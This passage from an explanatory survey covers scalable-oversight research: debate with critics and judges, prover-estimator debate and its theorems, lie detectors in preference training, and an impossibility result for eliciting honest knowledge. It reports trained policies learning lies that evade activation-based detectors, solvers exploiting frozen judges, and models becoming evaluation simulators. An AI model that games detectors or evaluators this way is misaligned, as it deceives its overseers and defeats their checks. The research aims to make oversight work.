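| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 98% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 94% → 97% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 67% → 16% |
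| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 61% → 25% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must have better judgment than the judge, and that the judge must check the critic's claims rather than summarize them as testimony. They suggest measuring the critic's advantage on a labelled sample before relying on debate.

One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the solver's program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge tried the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge wrote its own test with n = 3 and s = 3, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected it.

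The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. The critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge incorrectly replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and accepted it with 99% confidence.

### Checking or copying

The evidence that the critic must be better than the judge is much stronger than the evidence that the judge must check the critic's claims. A judge that copied the critic would get the critic's score, and in the three successful pairings the judge scored within about 3 points of it. Copying would also explain the two failures, where the critic was no better than the judge. The two conditions were either both met or both unmet in all five pairings, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

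The rates of checking are also uncertain. A single AI model, Claude Opus, read the verdicts and decided whether each judge had done its own work, and no human confirmed its decisions. The sampling error on each rate for the programming tasks is roughly 10 to 13 points, far too small to explain a fall from 67% to 16%. However, a judge that writes out a check may still be following the critic.

In the June 2026 version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers lean towards the explanation that the judge copies the critic. The stronger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They say the judge is probably "just rubber stamping". Some of the drop must come from the difficulty of the problems, since critics tend to be wrong on harder ones.

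The update also adds three pairings on mathematics. Debate beat consultancy in two of them, including the gpt-oss pairing that had failed on programming. But the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate, so the critic mostly undid the harm done by the solver's defence of its own answer.

A critic can improve the solver's learning signal even if the judge merely copies the critic. Julian Michael, who worked on the story experiment, objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because judges with balanced verdicts score higher on it. The researchers therefore recalculated their results with Youden's J, the share of right solutions accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. This difference also determines how much a solver gains from being right. Their figures imply that it grew by 0.26 to 0.29 in the three successful pairings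 and barely changed in the two failures. They did not train a solver on these verdicts, so a solver might still learn to fool both the critic and the judge.

A better judge benefits less from a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, debate's advantage over consultancy on programming shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because verdicts improved under consultancy and stayed about the same under debate.

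Telling the judge to check harder does not reliably help. The original instructions told it to distrust the solver's defence and work through an example itself. Removing these and related instructions raised the 35B judge's macro-F1 under consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77, which reduced debate's advantage to 7.3 points. With the original instructions, this judge sometimes reported nonexistent bugs in correct programs that both debaters had accepted. The gpt-oss judge did worse without those instructions, partly because it began to format its verdicts incorrectly.

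### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges on 100 factual questions about science and technology, such as whether the United States restricted supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Each question had one true and one false answer. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one answer in three short turns, and the judges chose an answer before and after reading the debate. The study included 507 people, 92 of them in the main debate condition. The AI judges in the table received no instructions about what to believe, and the p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons.

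| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

GPT-5.2's improvement is only just significant, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. Gemma's decline is much clearer and left it no better than random guessing.

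Of the 54 people who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. Because accuracy started below 50%, some people might have improved just by changing a guess, but random switching would not produce such a difference. In a separate group of 80 people who questioned a lone adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

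Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The AI judges probably knew many of the answers from their training, so they had less to learn and more correct beliefs that a debate could overturn. After the debate, all of them except Gemma were still far more accurate than the human judges.

In another test, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start with either a true or a false general belief about each topic. A lone adviser, who argued for the true answer in half the sessions, moved accuracy towards 50% in both groups, from 92% to 75% with true beliefs and from 11% to 21% with false ones, as expected if the judge often deferred to the adviser. Debate instead moved each group slightly further towards its starting belief, though neither change was significant. A judge that resists misleading advice may also resist correct criticism.

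### Choosing what the judge sees

An AI judge's response to arguments depends on its general training, which makes it hard to tell how debate itself works. In August 2026, researchers avoided this problem with a game that has no arguments, adapted from an image experiment in Irving and colleagues' original debate paper. A small neural network judges which of ten classes an image belongs to from only 4 of its 36 cells. An agent that sees the whole image names a class and chooses which cells to reveal.

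In consultancy, the agent chooses all four cells to make its class look as likely as possible. In debate, an opponent chooses two of them to make that class look unlikely. The agents search the possible moves for the ones that work best on the judge, and they do not learn. The main measure is how often the agent names the true class, which corresponds to the accuracy of a solver's answer.

The researchers first trained the judge on randomly chosen cells, then froze it. They varied the agents' strength by letting them choose at random from a shorter or longer list of their best moves. The weakest agent reveals cells at random, so it names the class that the judge finds most likely on average. The table shows how often the agent named the true class. "Whitened" datasets have been processed to remove simple statistical differences between classes.

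| Images | Weakest agent | Strongest lone adviser | Strongest debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Handwritten digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| Animals and vehicles | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Animals and vehicles, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Stronger lone advisers were less truthful on all six datasets. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells, and the adviser needs only one that makes a wrong class look certain. An opponent who controls two of the cells can usually spoil such a combination. But even at the best level of strength, debate beat the weakest lone adviser by at most 2.9 points. The opponent helped mostly by stopping the adviser from exploiting the judge's mistakes.

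### Training the judge

The researchers then trained judges to predict the true class from the cells that the agents chose, while the agents kept adapting to the judge. These judges also saw which class the agent had named. On handwritten digits, the agent named the true class 94.4% of the time in consultancy and 93.4% to 94.1% in two-turn debates, depending on the scoring rule. On whitened clothing images, it did so 75.5% of the time in consultancy and 75.4% to 76.2% in two-turn debates. The rates were lower in four-turn debates on both datasets.

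Debate's advantage had almost disappeared because consultancy had improved. On whitened clothing images, consultancy's accuracy was 50.6% with the frozen judge and about 75% with the trained one. The two set-ups used different networks and searches, so this comparison is rough, but training the judge seems to have fixed most of the weaknesses that the opponent in debate had protected against.

The trained judges mostly learned to believe the agent. Their accuracy was almost identical to the agent's, and hiding which player had revealed which cell made little difference. The agent still could not lie freely, because a judge trained on the true classes learns to doubt a claim when the cells contradict it, and the agent names whichever class the judge will find most convincing. The gpt-oss judge that ignored a correct warning about its solver's program was not trained this way.

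These results suggest that some of the benefit of debate in other experiments, including Kenton and colleagues' training runs, may come from using a frozen judge that a solver can exploit. Language models might still gain more from debate than these small networks did, because arguments can contain some of the reasoning the judge would otherwise have to do. Training a judge this way also requires correct answers, which are unavailable for the problems debate is ultimately meant for.

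A judge's training target can matter more than whether it has a critic. The researchers also trained 13 judges only to say whether the agent's claim was true. Their training error fell steadily, but with ten of them the agents ended up naming the true class about 10% of the time, no better than chance. In that situation, a judge that gives every claim a 10% probability of being true would be perfectly calibrated but would give the agent no reason to prefer the true class.

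## Prover-estimator debate: a calibrated estimator in the loop

In the debates described so far, the judge could read every argument in full. When an argument is too long for that, the debaters can split its conclusion into smaller claims, split one of those again, and continue until they reach a claim simple enough to judge. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often defeat this method with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find.

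Suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the range where the smaller factor could lie into ten parts, and claims that each part contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can only guess which. If the debate continues for five rounds, with the chosen part divided into ten each time, the honest debater has a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing the part that contains the factor in every round.

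Barnes and Christiano don't expect factoring itself to cause trouble, because the honest debater could probably explain to the judge why the flaw is hard to find. They were more worried by their experiments with human debaters, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. Judges can't simply reject long arguments, because many honest arguments look like obfuscated ones. An opponent can claim that any long argument probably contains a mistake, even if every step is correct.

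### Probabilities instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) replaces the critic with an estimator, which only states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover answers a yes-or-no question and defends the answer, much like the solver in ordinary debate. The payoffs below come from the paper's July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the original main theorem. The debate has d rounds of splitting, k counts down from d, and r is less than 1.

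1. The prover answers yes or no. The estimator gives a probability p that the right answer is yes, and a computer draws yes or no with that probability. The prover earns r^(d+1) if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right, then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, which can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true. The computer draws true or false for each one and works out whether the main claim would then hold.
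4. The prover earns r^k × s × (m − p). Here m is 1 if the main claim holds in the draw and 0 if it doesn't, and s is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right".
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round, and the estimator's probability for it becomes the new p.

After the last split, k is 0 and a human judge decides whether the chosen subclaim is true, which sets m. The estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's total. The stakes grow each round, so the estimator loses more by being caught late than it could have gained earlier.

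### A debate with one split

With d = 1 and r = 1/2, the initial reward is 0.25, the check on the split has a weight of 0.5, and the final judgment has a weight of 1. The table gives the prover's average payoffs in five invented debates. The prover always answers yes and says the estimator's probabilities are too low.

| Claim | Estimator's probability for the claim | For each subclaim | Initial reward | Check on the split | Final judgment | Total |
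|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, and any two of three true findings prove it | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Same | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Same | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |
| False, with an error hidden in one of ten necessary steps | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True, with ten necessary steps, all correct | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the second debate, the estimator wrongly doubts everything. If the three findings are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the chance that at least two hold is also 0.5, so the check on the split finds no inconsistency. But the judge then confirms the chosen finding, and the prover earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In the third debate, the estimator switches to the truth after the split, and the check detects the switch.

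The fourth debate contains an obfuscated argument. The estimator predicts that exactly one of the ten steps is wrong, with each equally likely. Whichever step the prover picks, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of 0. In ordinary recursive debate, the same argument would win 90% of the time.

In the last debate, the estimator gives the same probabilities as before, but now the argument is correct. The honest prover earns only 0.1, less than the 0.25 it would earn from a truthful estimator, so the estimator benefits from its false doubts.

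### What the theorem guarantees

To exclude cases like the last one, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most e in the probabilities of its subclaims cause an error of at most ρ × e in the probability of its conclusion. For the argument from three findings, ρ is 1.5, so errors of 0.1 can shift the conclusion's probability by at most 0.15. For the ten-step argument, ρ is 10, and the same errors can shift it by 1, from certainly true to certainly false. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ, so r = 1/2 is small enough for the three findings but not for the ten steps.

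The completeness guarantee applies to a prover that has a stable argument and knows the right answer to the question and to every subclaim that might come up. This prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is.

The soundness guarantee says that for every prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

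where η is a small error that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. Soundness does not require stability. An unstable argument can therefore stop an honest prover from winning, but it doesn't let a dishonest one win. The estimator's size is less reassuring, because the bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q). This is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Together, the guarantees limit how often the prover is wrong at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the prover commits to the best strategy it can find given that the estimator will respond as well as possible. A prover that is often wrong could get a higher reward by being honest, so it is not at equilibrium. If the prover lacks the required knowledge on at most 1% of questions and lacks a stable argument on at most another 1%, the proof implies that it answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly at equilibrium.

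Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but not persuaded that it changes much about obfuscation. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), she pointed out that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. That was true of the 2025 version, which required errors to shrink between the subclaims and the conclusion. The revision lets errors grow, but an argument with q necessary steps then has ρ = q, so the guaranteed payoff falls to 1/q^(d+1), no better than picking subclaims at random in ordinary recursive debate.

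A prover can make an argument more stable by collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and going by the majority. The protocol does not check that they are independent. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that an AI might supply many pieces of evidence that look independent but share a source. It also expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step, such as the interpretation of the question. (Removing the second player doesn't remove this requirement: one of the protocols that Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, designed for a single prover also needs conclusions that survive a few wrong human answers.)

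In reply to another comment, Irving adds that the two players need similar knowledge. If the prover is a much stronger model, it may find arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

### What the prover can learn from a good estimator

A nearly perfect discriminator leaves a GAN's generator with almost no gradient, and a perfect estimator might seem to do the same to the prover. Every payoff after the initial one is then 0. But the initial reward remains, and it is the only payoff whose formula includes the prover's answer. If the estimator gives the right answer a probability of p, the prover earns p × r^(d+1) on average for answering correctly and (1 − p) × r^(d+1) for answering wrongly. The difference is

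(2p − 1) × r^(d+1)

which is 0 when p is 0.5 and largest when p is 1. A better estimator therefore strengthens the learning signal for correct answers. What disappears is the reward for finding the estimator's mistakes.

As with verifiers and judges, calibration alone isn't enough, since a calibrated estimator that always outputs 0.5 gives the prover no reason to answer correctly. A prover that has the correct answers could still get a high reward in later rounds by identifying which probabilities are too low or too high, and this would push the estimator to improve. The theorem relies on the prover being unable to distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth on average, which is a stronger property than calibration.

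The signal can still be very small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates for a useful signal, compared with q^d for ordinary recursive debate. With ρ = 2, q = 10 and five rounds, that is 32 debates instead of 100,000. But the initial reward is then only 1/64, and later payoffs can add noise. If the estimator gives the final subclaim a probability of 0.5 and the prover can only guess, the last payoff is +0.5 or −0.5. Averaging that noise down to 1/64 takes about 1,000 debates. So the design prevents the signal from vanishing, but in long debates the signal may be too small to be practical.

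### From equilibrium to training

The theorem describes the equilibrium but not how to reach it. To prove that a good estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with uniform probabilities and correct them wherever the prover can distinguish them from the true answers. Each correction uses those answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain, so they acknowledge that the procedure "cannot be run". UK AISI suspects that any such construction needs exponential time.

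Gradient training also has trouble with games like this one, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017), Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved that a broad class of learning rules keeps returning close to its starting point instead of settling at an equilibrium. Gradient descent with discrete steps can even move away from the equilibrium, according to earlier work described in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019). The Dirac-GAN also moves away from its equilibrium when both players update simultaneously.

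Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always learns against an estimator close to its best response. This should help, but gradient methods search locally for improvements. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) therefore analyses local equilibria, which small changes in strategy do not improve. The prover-estimator theorem covers only equilibria that large changes don't improve either, so training might settle on a strategy that the theorem doesn't cover.

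In small games, training can succeed or fail depending on the rules. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, studied a prover that always argues for "yes" and a verifier that tries to be right. On a toy task, they proved that gradient descent leads to uninformative messages if the prover commits first, but to a reliable way of checking claims if both learn at once. On a small image-search task, at least 99% of the trained verifier's acceptances were correct, even against messages optimized to fool it. The failure they proved for a prover that commits first doesn't carry over directly to prover-estimator debate. The prover commits first there too, but it chooses its own answer and can get a higher reward for a correct one.

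Developers would therefore need evidence about the training as well as the protocol. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward.

### An attempt to train both players

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models as prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both players started as copies of the same Llama model, with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Larger commercial models were the oracle that judged whether claims were true. The estimator updated every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the oracle's verdicts. The prover updated once every five iterations, using GRPO with the usual KL penalty.

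Neither player learned much. With the 1-billion-parameter models, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover changed little from its starting model. With the larger models, the estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating and the prover's reward hovered near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it could read the passage.

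Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work at equilibrium may not be learnable by gradient training, and they call the failure structural rather than a result of small scale. The theory makes this plausible, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. They acknowledge that small models, noisy oracle verdicts and shallow debates probably contributed. Since the estimator was inaccurate and the arguments were incoherent, the experiment can't show what a prover learns when the theorem's conditions hold.

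The prover also had little opportunity to change, because the 1-billion-parameter run lasted at most 100 iterations and included no more than 20 rounds of prover updates. The prover's reward came directly from the oracle's verdicts instead of the original payoffs, so the experiment did not test whether those payoffs give a strong enough signal. The reported results compare the trained players only with untrained ones, and ordinary debate might have failed just as badly with these models.

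Guan and Hou propose a more informative sequence of experiments. Researchers would first make sure the oracle is reliable, then train the estimator on coherent subclaims until it is well calibrated, and then freeze it while the prover learns. The two players would train together only after that. If the prover still failed to improve against a good estimator and a reliable oracle, small models and noisy verdicts would be much less likely explanations.

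## Lie detectors in preference training

Judges, critics and estimators assess what a policy writes, while a lie detector reads the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) to estimate whether an answer is deceptive. Developers can use its flags to help decide which answers to reward. More accurate detectors make the trained policy more honest, but training a policy against a detector that misses too many lies is dangerous.

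*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, explains why a model's activations might reveal a lie. A model that lies strategically has to keep its story consistent, which probably requires it to keep track of the truth it is hiding. The hope is that a detector could enforce honesty where human raters cannot. A thorough search for deception in one coding agent's transcript could cost thousands of dollars, according to *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025). The worry is that the model will keep lying but stop setting off the detector, leaving the developer with a dishonest model and a detector that no longer works.

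### From flags to rewards

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a method called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). They built a dataset of 65,000 simulated conversations, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one conversation, a chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations. The truthful answer admits that the app recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the deceptive one denies any incident.

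The detector is a logistic regression, a weighted formula that turns activations from the middle of the network into a probability that the answer is a lie. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the conversations. Lowering the threshold for flagging an answer catches more lies but also flags more truthful answers. The detector could catch most lies while flagging only 0.1% of truthful answers, but catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

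Two simulated raters then score the answers. Flagged answers go to an expensive rater who recognizes lies, and the rest go to a cheap rater who prefers lies. A truthful answer earns 1, an undetected lie earns 2, and a detected lie earns −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an undetected lie beats the truthful answer 73% of the time, and a detected lie beats it 12% of the time.

If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for lying is

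−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

Lying therefore gets more reward on average than telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. If it catches 80%, the average reward for lying is −0.4, compared with 1 for the truth. A policy that can't predict which lies will go undetected should therefore be honest even with a fairly poor detector. But a policy that can find a lie the detector misses still gets the most reward by telling it.

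The same formula shows why developers might use a detector instead of random checks. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie, and a cheaply trained detector catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of truthful answers. The expensive rater then reviews about 15% of all answers, including those needed to train the detector. If the developer instead picked the same number of answers at random for the rater to review, lying would earn an average reward of about 1.5, more than telling the truth.

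### How often the trained policies lied

Cundy and Gleave mainly trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. They first trained it to imitate the answers the raters chose, then trained it further with one of two methods. With GRPO, the model writes eight answers to each prompt and learns from the scores of a reward model trained on the raters' choices. With direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from the dataset's answer pairs without writing any of its own. The detector only helps label the dataset, and its score is never used as the reward.

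The table shows three of the trained policies. The third column follows from the labelling rule, and the last gives the share of lies in answers to 100 test prompts.

| Training method | Lies in the dataset that the detector catches | Pairs in which the raters choose the lie | Lies among the trained policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

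*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that GRPO policies lied in more than 85% of answers when the detector caught 60% to 70% of lies, and in less than 25% when it caught over 80%. DPO policies never lied in more than 65% of answers, even with the weakest detectors. The best policies lied less often than the original Llama model they were trained from, which lied in 22% of answers.

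In the 57% case, the raters chose the truthful answer in most pairs, yet the policy lied almost every time. The detector caught 57% of the lies in the dataset but almost none of the lies the policy learned to tell. A lower threshold would still have caught many of them, but with more false alarms. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier failed in a similar way.

These experiments compare weak detectors with strong ones, but they don't compare a weak detector with no detector. Without any detector, the cheap rater would prefer the lie in 73% of pairs, so the policy would probably have become deceptive anyway. The clearer harm from a weak detector is that the developer can no longer rely on it to catch the remaining lies.

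### Why accuracy, less exploration and an honest starting point help

A more accurate detector leaves fewer undetected lies in the training data, so the reward model has fewer examples for learning what those lies have in common. Cundy and Gleave examined this with a second reward model, which learned from the exact rewards instead of the raters' noisy choices. It recognized about 70% of the undetected lies when the detector caught about 60% of all lies, about 35% when the detector caught 88%, and almost none when the detector caught nearly all. They doubt that this effect fully explains the results, because a modest change in recognition accompanied a jump in lying from about 25% to 90%.

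The second reward model was more accurate than the ordinary one, but it made the policies more deceptive because the labels it learned from favoured undetected lies. Training with it produced honest policies only when the detector caught at least about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the ordinary model.

Exploration matters because a policy that tries many answers has more chances to find a lie that passes. Suppose it writes eight lies in response to one prompt, and the detector has the same chance of catching each one, independently of the others. If that chance is 80%, at least one lie passes 83% of the time. If it is 99%, at least one passes only 8% of the time. GRPO can then reinforce the lie that passes, provided the reward model's scores distinguish it from lies that are caught. DPO trains on only one lie per prompt, and its policies seem to have learned mostly how often the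 raters prefer lies in general.

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, strengthening this penalty cut the share of deceptive answers from as much as 95% to as little as 25%. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught 91%. The penalty promotes honesty only because the starting model is fairly honest, and it would preserve a dishonest model's habits too. Cundy and Gleave also question whether developers of the most capable models could use such a strong penalty, since training for reasoning models tends to use weaker ones.

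### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, letting each move about the same distance from its starting model. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. (They measured this with one fixed threshold, stricter than the one used in training, so some of these lies might have triggered the training detector.)

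With weaker detectors, larger reward models also learned the cheap rater's preference for undetected lies more accurately, which should make policies more deceptive. But larger models were more honest before reinforcement learning, which more than offset this effect. In most experiments, the starting model's rate of undetected lying predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference for such lies did.

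The main practical problem was false alarms on unfamiliar data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on the MASK benchmark and applied them to Cundy and Gleave's conversations. For Qwen models, detectors set to catch 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. False alarms waste the expensive rater's time, but they did not noticeably increase deception. With detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, undetected lies made up only about 10% to 20% of answers, even when the developers rejected every flagged answer without review. The experiments did not measure whether rejecting so many truthful answers made the policies less capable.

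All these results come from simulated raters and from lies that contradict facts stated in the conversation. Outside such a dataset, a developer may not know how many lies a detector catches. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that measuring this requires examples researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that they lack such examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight detectors that differ most in their training data, which affects how well they separate lying from features that happen to accompany it.

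Developers can also use a detector's output directly as the reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite research in which this taught policies to hide deception from the detector, unless the KL penalty or the penalty for deception was strong enough. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had more success with a related problem, claims that a model makes up. They rewarded a policy for retracting or correcting such claims, using detectors that read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The policy could not alter that copy, but it could still change its own text. The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the policy making fewer of them. The rest came from flagging and correcting claims it had already made.

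### What the impossibility theorem covers

The experiments leave open whether better feedback could guarantee an honest policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on behaviour alone cannot. It studies a problem from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center. In the report's main example, a model predicts what a camera will show and may know that someone has tampered with the camera. Developers want the model to report any tampering, but they cannot see it themselves, so they cannot directly reward the right answer.

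Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the one the model considers most likely to be true. They contrast an honest model with an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. Their main theorem makes three central assumptions:

- The reward depends only on what the developers can observe, and the evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess.
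- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations.
- The training method is indifferent between models that perform optimally in every training situation, so it might produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. Suppose an engineer correctly labels 1,000 programs as working or faulty. An honest model and a simulator that predicts the engineer's labels both get a perfect score, so the training data favours neither. They differ only when a new program has a fault that the engineer would miss, which the honest model labels as faulty and the simulator labels as working.

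A second theorem covers evaluators that make predictable mistakes during training. If the evaluator always overlooks a certain kind of fault, a model scores higher by overlooking it too. Under some further technical conditions, every model that performs optimally in training is then dishonest. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect.

Both theorems assume that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so they leave out the difficulty of translating between different concepts. The main theorem shows that training isn't guaranteed to go right, but it doesn't give the probability that it will go wrong. Real training methods may favour honest models for reasons other than reward. With a KL penalty towards an honest starting model, for example, the training method is no longer indifferent between honest and dishonest models.

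Friedl and colleagues prove their theorems for feedback on a model's behaviour and leave feedback based on its internals to future work. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector gives feedback only on the policy's behaviour. It reads the activations of the original model, not those of the policy under training, so its score for an answer depends only on the prompt and the text. Because the detector misses some lies in a learnable way, the reasoning behind the second theorem applies, and the policy with the highest possible reward is deceptive. Cundy and Gleave's honest policies must have stayed honest because training did not reach that optimum.

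A detector that reads the policy's own activations could fall outside the theorems, since its score can depend on what the policy believes. *Split Personality Training* (2026) makes a practical version of this point. If an outside reviewer could have produced the training signal from the model's output alone, the model's easiest strategy is to simulate that reviewer. But reading activations does not guarantee honesty. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a system that can access a model's internal state but uses it only as a source of randomness, and still gives answers that a human would believe.

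Such a detector would also have to stay accurate while training changes the activations it reads. FAR.AI's team expects deception to be harder to hide in a policy's activations than in its text, because suppressing existing internal representations tends to make a model less capable. But they do not think lie detectors are ready to be a training signal. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) summarizes a meeting of about 25 researchers, where several groups considered robustness to such training a major research question in its own right.

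## When more accurate information hurts: results from economics

Economists have found cases in which true information leaves people worse off even though everyone responds to it sensibly. They have also worked out some conditions under which this can't happen. The harm in these cases doesn't come from errors, as it does when a lie detector misses lies or a verifier accepts nonsense.

### A single decision-maker

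Suppose a machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and an engineer has to guess which. For either kind of machine, an old test is right 70% of the time and a new one 90% of the time. The engineer could make the new test right only 70% of the time by flipping its result at random a quarter of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7). The engineer can therefore achieve anything with the new test that was possible with the old one, so the best use of the new test must be at least as good as the best use of the old.

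Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, generalized this argument. He calls one signal more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows every result the other allows. He proved that a signal is more informative whenever adding random noise to it can reproduce the other signal. He proved the converse only for two possible states of the world. Other mathematicians extended the converse to signals with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

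This standard requires more than higher average accuracy. Wu and colleagues' new distance model had a lower average error than the old one but was worse at long range. Adding noise to the new model's output probably could not reproduce the old model's, so Blackwell's theorem does not imply that the new model would yield a better car detector.

The decision-maker also has to use the signal correctly. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) note that Blackwell's analysis assumes someone who maximizes expected utility and knows exactly how the signal relates to the truth. A frozen component fails the second condition if it keeps correcting for a bias that an engineer has removed. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) proves that, with three or more possible states, only two continuous rules for revising beliefs ensure that a more informative signal never hurts: Bayes' law, the standard formula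 of probability theory, and never changing one's mind.

Even a perfect reasoner loses the guarantee when the result depends on what other people do as well as on the machine and the engineer's guess. Adding noise in private then does not restore the old situation, because the others may act on the same information or expect the engineer to act on it.

### A forecast that destroys insurance

Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that a true public forecast can hurt everyone who hears it. In a simple version, a storm will destroy the crop of one of two farmers, each equally likely to be hit, and the other will harvest 100 units. Each farmer's utility from x units is √x, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, which makes the farmers dislike risk. If they agree to share the harvest equally, each is certain to get 50 units, with a utility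 of √50, or about 7.07.

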